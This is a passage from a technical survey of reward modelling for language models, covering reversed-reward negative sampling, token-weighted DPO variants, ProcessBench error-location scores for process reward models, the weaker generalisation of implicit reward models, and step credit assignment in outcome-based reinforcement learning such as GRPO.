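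*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) searches for good text that a reward model scores low. The method starts with a policy trained to give preferred responses. At each position, it takes the policy's most likely next tokens and chooses the one with the lowest reward. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the finished responses were still good. The method found good responses with wrongly low rewards more effectively than random edits or prompting a language model for variations.

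Pathmanathan and Huang add these responses to the training data as positives, and the resulting reward models were on average more robust to changes such as padding and misspelling. The reversed-reward method would add very similar tokens as negatives, which would reinforce the error. The samplers differ in that Pathmanathan and Huang choose among the tokens of a policy already trained on preference pairs. But a fine-tuned reference model also gives most of its probability to acceptable tokens, so the risk is much the same.

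### Drift towards nonsense

A language model's vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and almost all of them are nonsense in any given context. Fine-tuning can change their tiny probabilities by large factors. Suppose the example with A, B and C also has a nonsense token whose probability fell from one in a million to one in a billion. The sampler picks it less than 0.1% of the time at $\lambda = 1$, 37% of the time at $\lambda = 2$, and more than 99% of the time at $\lambda = 3$.

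With 10,000 such tokens, nonsense would make up nearly 90% of the samples even at $\lambda = 1$. Those nonsense samples would contribute almost nothing to training, because the logistic loss gives each a weight of about 0.001.

The obvious fix is to restrict the sampler to tokens that are likely under the reference model, as Pathmanathan and Huang do with their policy. They also add a fluency term, since minimising the reward alone can produce incoherent text. (As printed, the term has the wrong sign and would favour unlikely tokens.) Restricting the sampler reduces nonsense but produces more false negatives, because the acceptable synonyms are also among the likely tokens.

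### Reverse-trained models and opposite prompts

The closest methods that have been tested use a reversed reward model to weight tokens rather than to sample them. *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on preference pairs with DPO and a second on the same pairs with the winning and losing responses swapped. In the Bradley–Terry model, this swap is equivalent to flipping the sign of the reward, so the ideal second model is the $\lambda = 1$ sampler applied to whole responses instead of single tokens.

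The reward for a token is $\log(\pi^+/\pi^-)$, where $\pi^+$ is the normal model and $\pi^-$ the reversed one. This reward is limited to between −0.5 and 1.5, and its exponential is the token's weight in another round of DPO, so tokens in winning responses have weights between 0.61 and 4.48. In losing responses the sign of the reward is reversed, so low-reward tokens get more weight.

The table shows results for LLaMA2-7B on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preference pairs about harmlessness. Each figure is the share of responses that Llama Guard, a safety classifier, labeled safe.

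| Token weights | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary DPO) | 74.4% |
| Random | 21% |
| From a harmless and a harmful prompt | 75.9% |
| From models fine-tuned on winning and on losing responses | 89.6% |
| From normal and reversed DPO | 96.7% |

A reverse-trained model can clearly help to identify important tokens when preference pairs are available. It's less clear that the reversal is needed. In theory, the log-ratio of the normal and reversed models for a whole response is twice the log-ratio of the normal and reference models, plus a constant. Liu and colleagues' main experiments don't test weights computed from only the normal and reference models.

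AlignDistil (2025) also trains a normal and a reversed DPO model and uses the contrast between them as a token reward. It then trains the policy to imitate a teacher whose logits combine those of several models, much as the sampler above combines $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Both AlignDistil and TIS-DPO need preference pairs, so neither learns from demonstrations alone.

Opposite prompts give a similar contrast without training a second model. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T-REG*, ask a language model to rewrite a response so that it becomes better, and separately so that it becomes worse. They compare the probabilities that the two prompts give to each token of the original response:

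$$\hat r = \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{better}}, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x_{\text{worse}}, y_{<t})}\right) - 0.5.$$

If "6" has a probability of 0.05 with the first prompt and 0.20 with the second, its reward is $0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3$. These rewards guide the token scores that DPO learns but don't replace the preference pairs. The paper reports win rates up to 3.8 points higher than DPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and up to 4.4 points higher on Arena-Hard, two tests of instruction following.

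Only the DPO part of T-REG requires preference pairs, so the "worse" prompt could also supply negatives for demonstrations. These negatives would not depend on the current reward, so they could not entrench its errors. But they would mix several faults, because the prompt describes a worse answer as unhelpful, incorrect, incoherent and verbose. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* similarly avoids rejected responses written by a model because the reward would also learn differences in length and style.

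The CRINGE loss, introduced by Adolphs and others in 2022, samples positive tokens instead of negative ones. For each token in text labelled as bad, it draws a likely alternative from the model's own predictions to serve as the positive. Because it requires labelled bad text, it isn't a demonstration-only method either.

### Negatives for demonstrations alone

*Reinforcement Learning without Human Feedback for Last Mile Fine-Tuning* (Solway, 2024) made negatives directly from demonstrations, using two sets of human-written summaries. The negatives were of five kinds: random tokens, summaries of other texts, summaries with the words shuffled, summaries that end in repetition, and copies of the input. Solway trained a reward model to give every token of a good summary a 1 and every token of a bad one a 0. The correct opening words of the summaries that end in repetition were therefore also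 labeled 0, which makes them false negatives.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this reward scored higher on BLEURT, an automatic measure of quality, than one fine-tuned on the same summaries, with 0.58 versus 0.57 on dialogues and 0.48 versus 0.37 on news articles. But cutting off the fine-tuned model's output at the first line break raised its scores to 0.58 and 0.49. The model had mainly learned from the reward to stop in time, and some of that must come from a separate penalty for every token beyond the length of the human summary.

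Such crude negatives can't teach a model to recognise subtle mistakes. Solway suggests adding invented facts and poor summaries as negatives. These would probably need a reward for the whole output, because a text may not be recognisably bad until late in it. *Position* (2026), a robotics paper, objects more broadly to reward models trained on shuffled or altered recordings of experts, arguing that good reward models need data on real bad behaviour.

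In *Discriminative Finetuning of Generative Large Language Models without Reward Models*, Guo, Hong and colleagues (2025) draw whole negative outputs from the model before fine-tuning, which corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, and add instructions to the prompt that encourage bad answers. They describe SPIN as using a loss like DPO's, with the demonstration as the winning response and the model's own output as the losing one, which is closer to $\lambda = -1$. Both methods work from demonstrations alone, but they train a policy rather than a separate step-level reward model.

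In the simplest version of discriminative fine-tuning, the loss for a demonstration $y$ is

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) + \tau \log \sum_{y'} \pi(y' \mid x)^{1/\tau},$$

where $y'$ runs over all possible outputs and $\tau$ is a temperature. At $\tau = 1$ the sum is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the loss is exactly that of ordinary fine-tuning. Below 1, the second term pushes down the outputs that the current model finds most likely, which is the opposite of what the reversed sampler does. Guo and colleagues report that their method beats ordinary fine-tuning and does about as well as fine-tuning followed by training on preferences.

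## How accurate the scores are on wrong steps and unfamiliar text

Most users want a step score to fall when a solution goes wrong, whatever quantity the score estimates. ProcessBench tests this directly, without using the scores to choose answers or train a policy. It contains solutions that various language models wrote to problems from GSM8K, MATH, and two harder, olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Each solution is labeled with the position of its first wrong step, or as having none. A PRM has to identify that exact step. If the first error is in step 3 and the PRM flags step 4, it gets no credit.

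### The F1 score

For each set, ProcessBench measures two accuracies. One, $a_{\text{err}}$, is the share of faulty solutions in which the PRM finds the first error. The other, $a_{\text{corr}}$, is the share of fully correct solutions in which it flags nothing. The F1 score is their harmonic mean,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\, a_{\text{err}}\, a_{\text{corr}}}{a_{\text{err}} + a_{\text{corr}}},$$

which is always closer to the lower of the two. On Omni-MATH, for instance, FreePRM found the first error in 27.7% of faulty solutions and accepted 72.6% of correct ones. Its F1 score is 40.1, whereas the ordinary average would be 50.2. A model that accepts every solution would have an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 score of 0.

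The F1 score depends on the threshold as well as on how well the PRM separates valid steps from invalid ones. A PRM that always scores valid steps at 0.9 and invalid ones at 0.6 separates them perfectly, but with a threshold of 0.5 it would never report an error. ProcessBench's protocol lets developers choose a shared threshold on one designated subset.

ProcessBench tests whether steps are valid, so a PRM that estimated prefix value perfectly could still do badly on it. It also can't measure whether a PRM detects a later correction, because its labels stop at the first error.

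### Label-free methods compared

The table gives F1 scores on the easiest and hardest sets and the average over all four sets. Gan and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and the four models built on Qwen3-4B. Sun and colleagues report the scores for FreePRM and the 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K. Gadetsky and colleagues report those for the unsupervised PRM, and Jia and colleagues report those for the remaining four models. The 48.4 for the unsupervised PRM is the average of its four published scores.

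| Method | Backbone | Training data | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Rollout labels filtered by a judge model | 81.8 | 66.2 | 70.5 |
| Reasoning state propagation | Qwen3-4B | Human step labels (a fifth of PRM800K) and final answers | 73.5 | 57.1 | 65.8 |
| Ordinary PRM | Qwen3-4B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 69.8 | 47.9 | 56.6 |
| Ordinary PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Human step labels (PRM800K) | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
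| Reasoning state propagation, outcomes only | Qwen3-4B | Final answers (AceMath solutions) | – | – | 56.2 |
| FreePRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers (Math-Shepherd solutions) | 74.2 | 40.1 | 53.0 |
| Unsupervised PRM | Qwen2.5-14B | Solutions without labels (PRM800K) | 58.3 | 39.8 | 48.4 |
| Softmax-weighted pooling | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers (Math-Shepherd solutions) | 65.7 | 19.9 | 40.2 |
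| Final answer copied to every step | Qwen3-4B | Final answers (AceMath solutions) | 49.9 | 28.2 | 37.6 |
| Implicit PRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Final answers | 45.2 | 25.1 | 32.5 |
| OmegaPRM | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Soft rollout labels | 44.8 | 18.4 | 30.8 |
| Math-Shepherd | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Hard rollout labels | 59.2 | 8.1 | 27.8 |

Small differences between studies mean little, because the backbones and training solutions differ. The cleanest comparison is within Jia and colleagues' experiments, where the methods share a backbone. The implicit PRM, which needs no rollouts, beat the PRM trained on hard rollout labels there, and again on a smaller backbone, Llama-3.2-3B (30.9 against 21.8).

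Softmax-weighted pooling did better still, but its lead on the larger backbone is fragile. The runner-up, PQM, which learns to rank steps and relies on rollouts, scored two points lower, at 38.1, but did better on both olympiad sets. Jia and colleagues chose the pooling temperature on the MATH subset of ProcessBench, and without that subset the average lead shrinks to one point. The result on Llama-3.2-3B is more convincing because pooling beat the next best method by 6.7 points without a change in temperature.

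FreePRM scored about 13 points higher than pooling with the same backbone and the same training solutions. Jia and colleagues didn't include FreePRM in their comparison, so the two scores come from different papers. Different test procedures probably don't explain the gap, since both papers give nearly the same score for a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels (27.8 and 28.9). But FreePRM's training seems unstable. Sun and colleagues trained it on 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the data and got average scores of 49.1, 41.7, 44.3, 46.4 and 53.0. Doubling the data from 20% to 40% should not lower the score by seven points, so a single run could easily be off by several points in either direction. Even the worst of the five runs scored slightly higher than pooling.

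The FreePRM abstract compares FreePRM's score of 53.0 with 28.9 for a "fully supervised" PRM, which was trained on Math-Shepherd's automatic rollout labels rather than human judgements. A PRM of the same size trained on human labels scored 56.5. FreePRM beat that PRM by 6 points on GSM8K but scored much lower on OlympiadBench, with 39.0 against 50.7.

Another useful baseline is a language model with no PRM training. Sun and colleagues list scores for models prompted to criticise a solution step by step, with a majority vote over several critiques. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 52.2 this way, while the PRM that Gadetsky and colleagues trained from the same model scored 48.4. They report an improvement over a weaker way of using the original model, which reads off the probability of a plus or minus sign after each step and averages 37.2. Their PRM takes much less compute to run than a vote over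 written critiques, but these scores don't show that training added knowledge the original model lacked.

### Missed errors and false alarms

Nearly every method does worse on harder problems, but some drop much more than others. The PRM trained on hard rollout labels fell from 59.2 on GSM8K to 8.1 on Omni-MATH, while Qwen2.5-Math-PRM fell only from 81.8 to 66.2. The first model's training problems came from GSM8K and MATH, so Omni-MATH's olympiad problems were unfamiliar to it as well as difficult.

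Models with similar F1 scores can also behave very differently. On Omni-MATH, FreePRM scores 40.1 and the unsupervised PRM 39.8. The unsupervised PRM found the first error in 34% of faulty solutions, compared with FreePRM's 27.7%, but it accepted only 48% of correct solutions. Someone checking proofs with it would therefore get a false alarm on more than half of the correct ones. FreePRM would give fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

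The balance between rejecting correct solutions and missing errors can shift between training runs. On OlympiadBench, the FreePRM model trained on 60% of the data accepted 89.4% of correct solutions and found 15.7% of first errors. The model trained on 80% accepted 40.4% and found 27.4%. Some of the variation in FreePRM's scores may therefore reflect where the threshold falls rather than how much the model has learned.

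### Two different kinds of pseudo-label

Gan and colleagues report an average F1 score of 2.1 for a baseline they call Pseudo-Label PRM. This baseline is a different method from FreePRM, which also trains on what Sun and colleagues call pseudo-labels, so the score does not contradict FreePRM's results.

FreePRM gives each step the label of the final answer. The Pseudo-Label PRM starts with human step labels for a fifth of PRM800K and then labels the steps of other solutions with its own predictions. For further training, it labels a step "valid" if its predicted probability of being valid is at least 0.9, and "invalid" if the probability is 0.1 or below. Steps in between get no label. The model starts labeling steps this way at the beginning of training, before it has learned much.

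Training a model on its own confident predictions can reinforce an early bias. If the model is biased towards "valid", it labels many steps "valid", trains on those labels and becomes more biased. An F1 score of 2.1 means that the lower of the two accuracies is between about 1% and 2%, so the trained model must give nearly the same verdict whatever the solution. Its results in choosing answers fit this explanation. For four of the six models that generated candidates, selection with the Pseudo-Label PRM was within 0.2 points of taking a single sample, as it would be if the candidates' scores were nearly identical.

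In Gan and colleagues' experiments, the method closest to FreePRM is the PRM with the final answer copied to every step, which scored 37.6. This is the same method as FreePRM without its two additions, a random buffer and extra weight on the last step. Sun and colleagues trained that version on 20% of their data, and it scored 28.5. The buffer raised the score to 34.3, and the extra weight raised it to 49.1. The two papers' results are therefore consistent, but Gan and colleagues tested neither addition, so their results don't confirm the 20-point gain.

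### Why good answer selection can hide missed errors

Many papers evaluate PRMs by best-of-N, which is easier to run because it needs only final answers. Zhenru Zhang and colleagues on the Qwen team criticised this practice in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (January 2025). Language models sometimes reach a right answer through wrong steps, and best-of-N counts such a solution as a success. A PRM that does not penalise the wrong steps can therefore get a higher best-of-N score than one that does.

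Suppose the pencil problem has two candidate solutions. The first wrongly puts the cost of the packs at 6 euros, but a second error, in the subtraction, produces the correct answer of 12 euros. The second is valid until the last step, which calculates 20 − 8 as 13. A PRM that detects every error should reject both, and if it has to choose, its task gives no reason to prefer the first. A model that only recognises plausible final answers picks the first and gets full credit.

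Zhang and colleagues also found that many existing PRMs gave their lowest score to the final-answer step in a large share of solutions. Such a PRM works much like an ORM, even though it returns a score for each step.

Errors in the scores of earlier steps are hard to notice because researchers usually rank candidates by the score of the last step alone, as Sun and colleagues, Gan and colleagues, and Gadetsky and colleagues all did. The earlier scores have no direct effect on the choice, so a good result is weak evidence that they are right.

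The table compares the two measures. The best-of-N figures are average percentages of correct answers on MATH-500. They are comparable only within a study, because the studies generated candidates with different models.

| Study | PRM | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Softmax-weighted pooling | 40.2 | 55.2 |
| | Implicit PRM | 32.5 | 49.6 |
| | OmegaPRM | 30.8 | 46.1 |
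| | Math-Shepherd | 27.8 | 53.8 |
| Gan and colleagues | Reasoning state propagation | 65.8 | 74.4 |
| | Human step labels | 56.6 | 69.1 |
| | Final answer copied to every step | 37.6 | 73.9 |
| | Pseudo-Label PRM | 2.1 | 66.1 |

Among the PRMs in the table, the best error finder in each study was also the best at choosing answers, but otherwise the two measures are only weakly related. In the first group, the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's labels had the worst F1 score but was second best at choosing answers. In the second group, the PRM trained on human labels was far better at finding errors than the one trained on copied final answers, but almost 5 points worse at choosing answers.

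The human-labelled PRM may have done badly at selection because its training data included few steps that come after an error. The PRM800K labellers stopped at the first error, but the last step of a faulty solution usually comes after one, and selection depends on that step's score.

When the candidates come from a strong model, best-of-N barely distinguishes PRMs. Gadetsky and colleagues used several PRMs to choose among eight answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. At least one of the eight was correct on 69.1% of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM chose a correct answer 60.6% of the time, and RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, a public PRM with an F1 score of 26.6, did so 60.0% of the time. The unsupervised PRM matched the supervised ones here, as Gadetsky and colleagues say, but all ten PRMs in the comparison fell between 60.0% and 60.8%.

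Zhang and colleagues used consensus filtering to deal with noisy rollout labels. A language model judge locates the first error in each solution, and the solution stays in the training data only if the rollout labels give the same location. In the pencil solution that a strong completer usually repairs, the hard rollout label for "4 packs cost 6 euros" is "correct", but a competent judge would label it "wrong", so the filter would drop the solution. This removes many of the cases in which prefix value and validity differ.

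The team used the method to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which has the highest score in the first table. A PRM with a similar backbone, trained on Math-Shepherd's unfiltered labels, scored 28.9. The difference of over 40 points can't all come from filtering, because the training solutions differed too.

### Whether step labels are still necessary

The best evidence for step labels comes from Gan and colleagues, who found that without them, reasoning state propagation gets much worse at locating errors but hardly worse at choosing answers. More outcome labels didn't make up for the lost precision. Raising the ratio of outcome-labelled to step-labelled solutions from 1:1 to 9:1 improved beam search by about 3 points but hardly changed the ProcessBench score. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that their method lags behind PRMs trained on human step labels.

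Outcome labels can improve a PRM that already has step labels. An ordinary PRM trained on human step labels scored 56.6. Also training it to predict the final answer's label at the last step of other solutions raised the score to 61.5, without any new step labels.

By contrast, the version of reasoning state propagation trained only on outcomes scored 56.2, about the same as the ordinary PRM trained on human labels. A good method can apparently make up for missing step labels, at least when compared with a simple method that has a modest number of them. However, filtering the outcome data with another reward model may have helped.

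An experiment by Jia and colleagues suggests that outcome labels fall short more because of what they measure than because they are coarse. They took solutions from PRM800K and gave each a single label saying whether the human labellers had found any wrong step in it. Unlike a final-answer label, this label doesn't count a solution as correct when it reaches the right answer through a wrong step. With these labels and a temperature of 0.2, pooling came close to a PRM trained on all the step labels. The model seems able to find the errors by itself if the label for the whole solution is accurate.

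However, this doesn't reduce the work of step labelling much, because a labeller checking whether a solution contains a wrong step has to read until they find one, and then they also know where it is. The result also depends on the temperature, since higher and lower values did worse on ProcessBench.

A model can make the step judgements instead of people. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM gets its labels from rollouts and a judge model, and the noise-aware method described earlier also uses a judge to correct rollout labels. Both replace the cost of paying labellers with the cost of running a capable model, and the PRM may miss the same kinds of error that the judge misses.

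Gadetsky and colleagues argue instead that a PRM can be very useful without locating errors perfectly, since their own model lags on ProcessBench but still performs well in choosing answers and in reinforcement learning. That is a fair argument for those uses, but it doesn't help someone who wants to find the wrong step in a proof. PRMs trained on step judgements are clearly better at that, especially on the hardest problems.

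### Paraphrases and the implicit reward

ProcessBench tests unfamiliar problems, but wording can also be unfamiliar. In 2024 Yong Lin and colleagues observed that the reward model implied by DPO generalises less well than an ordinary one, especially to data unlike what it was trained on. Noam Razin, Lin and others investigated the cause in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* They compared implicit reward models, which use the log-ratio, with explicit ones, which add a separate output layer (a "head") to the same language model. They trained both kinds on the same preference pairs with the same loss.

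A language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation $h$. An explicit reward model computes its reward from the representation of the whole response. Suppose training takes one small step on a pair in which people preferred $y^w$ to $y^l$, and that only the head changes. The reward of some other response $\bar y$ then changes by

$$\Delta r(\bar y) = c\,\langle h_{\bar y},\, h_{y^w} - h_{y^l} \rangle,$$

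where $c$ is a positive number and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when two lists point in the same direction. The words of $\bar y$ matter only through its representation. Since representations largely encode meaning, a paraphrase of the preferred response should gain reward too.

With an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. For single-token responses to the same prompt, and with the representations again held fixed, the general formula reduces to

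$$\Delta r(a) = c'\left(\mathbf{1}[a = y^w] - \mathbf{1}[a = y^l] - \pi(y^w) + \pi(y^l)\right),$$

where $c'$ is positive and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, "4 packs cost 4 × 2 =", the next token is "8" with probability 0.60 and "6" with probability 0.25. Training on a pair that prefers "8" to "6", with $c' = 1$, raises the reward of "8" by 0.65 and lowers that of "6" by 1.35. It also lowers the rewards of "eight" and "six" by 0.35 each, although "eight" is correct, so the model learns nothing about which of these two words is better.

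The paper's main theorem builds on this idea. If the representations stay fixed and all training responses are one token long, an implicit reward model never does better than chance on pairs of tokens it didn't see in training. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations of good and bad responses are well separated. The experiments dropped both assumptions, which are strong because real responses are longer and training normally changes the representations.

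In a deliberately simple experiment, the researchers used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree, which training treated as preferred, and four that disagree. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training had pushed the implicit models' rewards for reworded responses in the wrong direction, as the theory predicts can happen. This is an extreme case because the models had only eight responses to learn from.

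The more realistic tests used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. One set of reward models learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general conversations, and another from RewardMATH, a dataset of maths solutions. The table shows how often each set gave the better response the higher score.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out conversations | 75.2% | 64.6% |
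| UltraFeedback | The same, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Maths from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Conversations and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the most worrying for implicit PRMs. They were almost perfect on held-out problems from their own dataset but close to chance on maths from another benchmark, where the explicit models had no difficulty. Testing only on held-out data from the same dataset would not have revealed the problem.

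But implicit models do better than explicit ones on some unfamiliar text. After training on conversations, they judged maths and code, which were new subjects, 10 points better than the explicit models did. The researchers don't know why. Their explanation for why implicit models do worse on other unfamiliar text covers only familiar content in new wording.

They also prove that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them, which rules out the rival explanation that its task is harder because it must do both. An implicit model can score every correct response above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$ even if training raises the total probability of correct responses by no more than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$ and a margin of 0.1, that factor is 7.4. If the reference model solves a problem once in a million attempts,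 the trained model might solve it only about seven times in a million and still rank every correct solution above every incorrect one.

To check this, they trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. On new networks, the implicit models distinguished correct routes from incorrect ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. However, the implicit models never produced a correct route. This makes Yuan and colleagues' trade-off less surprising, since a model can become better at scoring solutions without becoming better at writing them.

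All of these tests concern complete responses. A change of wording probably affects step scores at least as much, because a step has fewer tokens and one unusual word makes up more of its total. Chen and colleagues' observation that a DPO reward model gave its largest rewards to line breaks supports this expectation. ProcessBench may partly expose the weakness, since its solutions come from many models with different styles, but it can't isolate the effect of wording because the problems and the kinds of error also vary. A direct test would reword the valid steps of ProcessBench solutions and check whether the reward model still flags the same step.

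### Rewards from demonstrations

There is much less evidence on whether rewards learned from demonstrations can find errors. None of the demonstration-based methods described earlier has a reported ProcessBench score. The only evidence for the token rewards that Li, Vu and colleagues took from fine-tuning is one overtime-pay problem in which the reward fell at an altered digit.

In the most systematic test, by Fanconi and colleagues, the reward usually dropped close to an altered number or operator. Errors that language models make on their own are often harder to spot, such as when a solution leaves out a condition. The method also relied on matching final answers, so the result doesn't show what demonstrations can do alone.

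The closest thing to a ProcessBench result for an imitation-derived reward is the 37.2 that Gadetsky and colleagues got from an instruction-tuned model's probabilities without PRM training. But they asked the model to judge each step and used the probability of its verdict. Imitation-derived rewards, such as the endogenous reward, use the probability of the step itself, which depends on wording as well as correctness. The endogenous reward did little better than chance at picking the better of two maths responses, which is an easier task than finding the first wrong step in one.

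## Whether reinforcement learning gains from step rewards

A PRM that finds errors well may still be a poor source of reward. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* argues that researchers should judge PRMs by how much they help a policy learn, since that is their main use. The baseline for comparison is reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, which requires no PRM. Sceptics argue that this baseline already provides most of the benefits expected of step rewards.

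### Recovering step rewards from totals

The theoretical argument comes from *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, by Zeyu Jia, Alexander Rakhlin and Tengyang Xie. They consider a dataset that records only the total reward of each output. A learner can use least squares to fit a step-reward function whose sum over each output is as close as possible to the recorded total, then use the fitted rewards in any algorithm that takes step rewards.

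The fit is accurate for outputs like those in the data, but a newly trained policy writes different ones. How much this matters depends on coverage. Let $\pi_0$ be the policy that wrote the data, and let $d^\pi(s_h, a_h)$ be the probability that a policy $\pi$ reaches state $s_h$ at step $h$ and takes action $a_h$ there. The coverage coefficient is the largest ratio

$$C = \max_h \sup_{s_h, a_h} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h, a_h)}{d^{\pi_0}(s_h, a_h)}.$$

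If the new policy takes some step 20% of the time and the old one took it 2% of the time, $C$ is at least 10. For outputs of $H$ steps, $N$ outputs in the data and a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the error in a policy's estimated total reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

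Learning from recorded step rewards usually requires the same kind of coverage, so learning without them increases the data needed by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. The obvious analysis would use probability ratios for whole outputs instead of single steps, and these can be exponentially larger.

To see why single steps are enough, suppose two different openings lead to the same state and the data contain the same continuations after both. The fitted totals are about right in both cases, and the errors after the shared state are identical, so the errors before it must be about equal. The accumulated error therefore depends only on the state reached. The error on one step is the difference between two such values, and these differences cancel over a complete output, as they do in potential-based shaping. So the fitted rewards give new policies the right totals, even if the rewards for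 individual steps are wrong.

The result is less helpful for language models than it looks, because $C$ can be very large for them. Their state is the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. The last state and action together contain the complete output, so $C$ is as large as the ratio for whole outputs. Suppose a problem requires ten choices between two options, only one sequence of choices is right, and $\pi_0$ chooses at random. For a policy that always finds the right sequence, $C$ is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. Outcome data are still no worse than step data by this measure, but learning from either may take a very large sample.

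Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that the advantage function of any policy is an optimal process reward, whereas using prefix values as rewards can lead to a worse policy. For example, suppose a problem has a starting value of 0.5 and two three-step solutions. The prefix values are 0.3, 0.4 and 1 in the solution that succeeds, and 0.9, 0.9 and 0 in the one that fails. They sum to 1.7 for the success and 1.8 for the failure, so training a policy on the sum would favor the failing solution. The advantages, which here are the changes in value at each step, sum to +0.5 for the success and −0.5 for the failure.

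If step rewards are exact advantages, they don't change which policy is best. They can only help training reach that policy sooner or with less noise.

### Step credit inside group-relative training

Much current training on final answers uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs and gives every token of output $i$ the same advantage, $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the output's reward and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the group's rewards. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) proves that this method still takes individual steps into account if some outputs in the group begin with the same tokens.

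Suppose the group has six solutions to the pencil problem. Four begin with "12 pencils make 4 packs", and three of those succeed. The other two begin with "12 pencils make 6 packs" and fail. Half the group succeeds and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The correct first line therefore gets +1 three times and −1 once, an average of +0.5. We get the same number by treating the line's success rate, 0.75, as its reward and computing $(0.75 - 0.5)/0.5$. The wrong first line gets −1 both times.

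GRPO is thus equivalent to training with rollout labels, where the other outputs in the group serve as the rollouts. The proof assumes one update per batch and a version of the loss that weights all tokens equally, both of which are common.

Because the equivalence is exact, it doesn't reveal any extra information in GRPO's updates. The step rewards exist only where outputs match token for token. A solution that begins "12 pencils are 4 packs" expresses the same idea as "12 pencils make 4 packs" but contributes nothing to the estimate for that step. After the outputs diverge, every token gets the result of its own output. But Sullivan and Koller report that shared openings are very common when GRPO trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths problems.

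They also identify a flaw in GRPO that weakens the sceptical conclusion. Suppose a model writes six solutions to a problem about counting numbers divisible by 3 or 5. Three share the same valid first step, but only one of those succeeds, while two of the other three succeed. The shared step gets an average advantage of −0.33, so training makes it less likely even though it is valid and led to a correct solution once.

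Sullivan and Koller's variant of GRPO, λ-GRPO, adds a normalising factor to the loss to correct for the uneven number of outputs per step. They report higher accuracy than GRPO and about twice the training speed, with negligible extra computation. This is some evidence that better step credit helps, since λ-GRPO uses the same outcomes as GRPO and no separate PRM.

### Learning to judge steps from final answers

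A policy trained on final answers may also become a good judge of steps. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions. DeepSeek-R1 had an average F1 score of 83.5 and QwQ-32B had 83.7, compared with 78.3 for the highest-scoring process reward model (PRM), which had 72 billion parameters.

Reasoning models have an advantage here because they write out an analysis before giving a verdict. A more informative comparison for QwQ-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary language model of the same size from the same developer, which scored 49.3. But reinforcement learning can't explain the whole gap, because R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 76.7, and DeepSeek trained it by fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, without further reinforcement learning. Much of the ability apparently comes from reasoning at length, which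 a model can also learn by imitation.

Feng and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter base model on final answers and tracked its F1 scores and accuracy. Both rose, but on GSM8K and MATH most of the rise in F1 came in the first 80 training steps, before most of the gain in accuracy. They take this as a sign that the model learns to recognise valid reasoning before it can produce it. A simpler explanation for part of the early rise is that a base model first has to learn to follow the instructions and give a verdict.

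They also found that models judge solutions better when they can solve the problem themselves. From their counts, DeepSeek-R1 correctly judged 82% of solutions to problems it solved and 69% of solutions to the others. The difference could come from the problems rather than the model, because hard problems are harder to solve and their solutions are harder to judge.

Feng and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter PRM to choose among up to 64 answers from DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B to competition problems, and it often did worse than a majority vote. This is stronger evidence against using PRMs for training, because if a PRM can't recognise a strong policy's better answers, its rewards are unlikely to improve that policy much. Having the models rank their own answers worked better, but on difficult problems fewer than 10% of the solutions they accepted were correct.

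None of these experiments trained a policy with step rewards. They show that outcome training can produce a good judge, but a policy might have learned both skills faster with step rewards.

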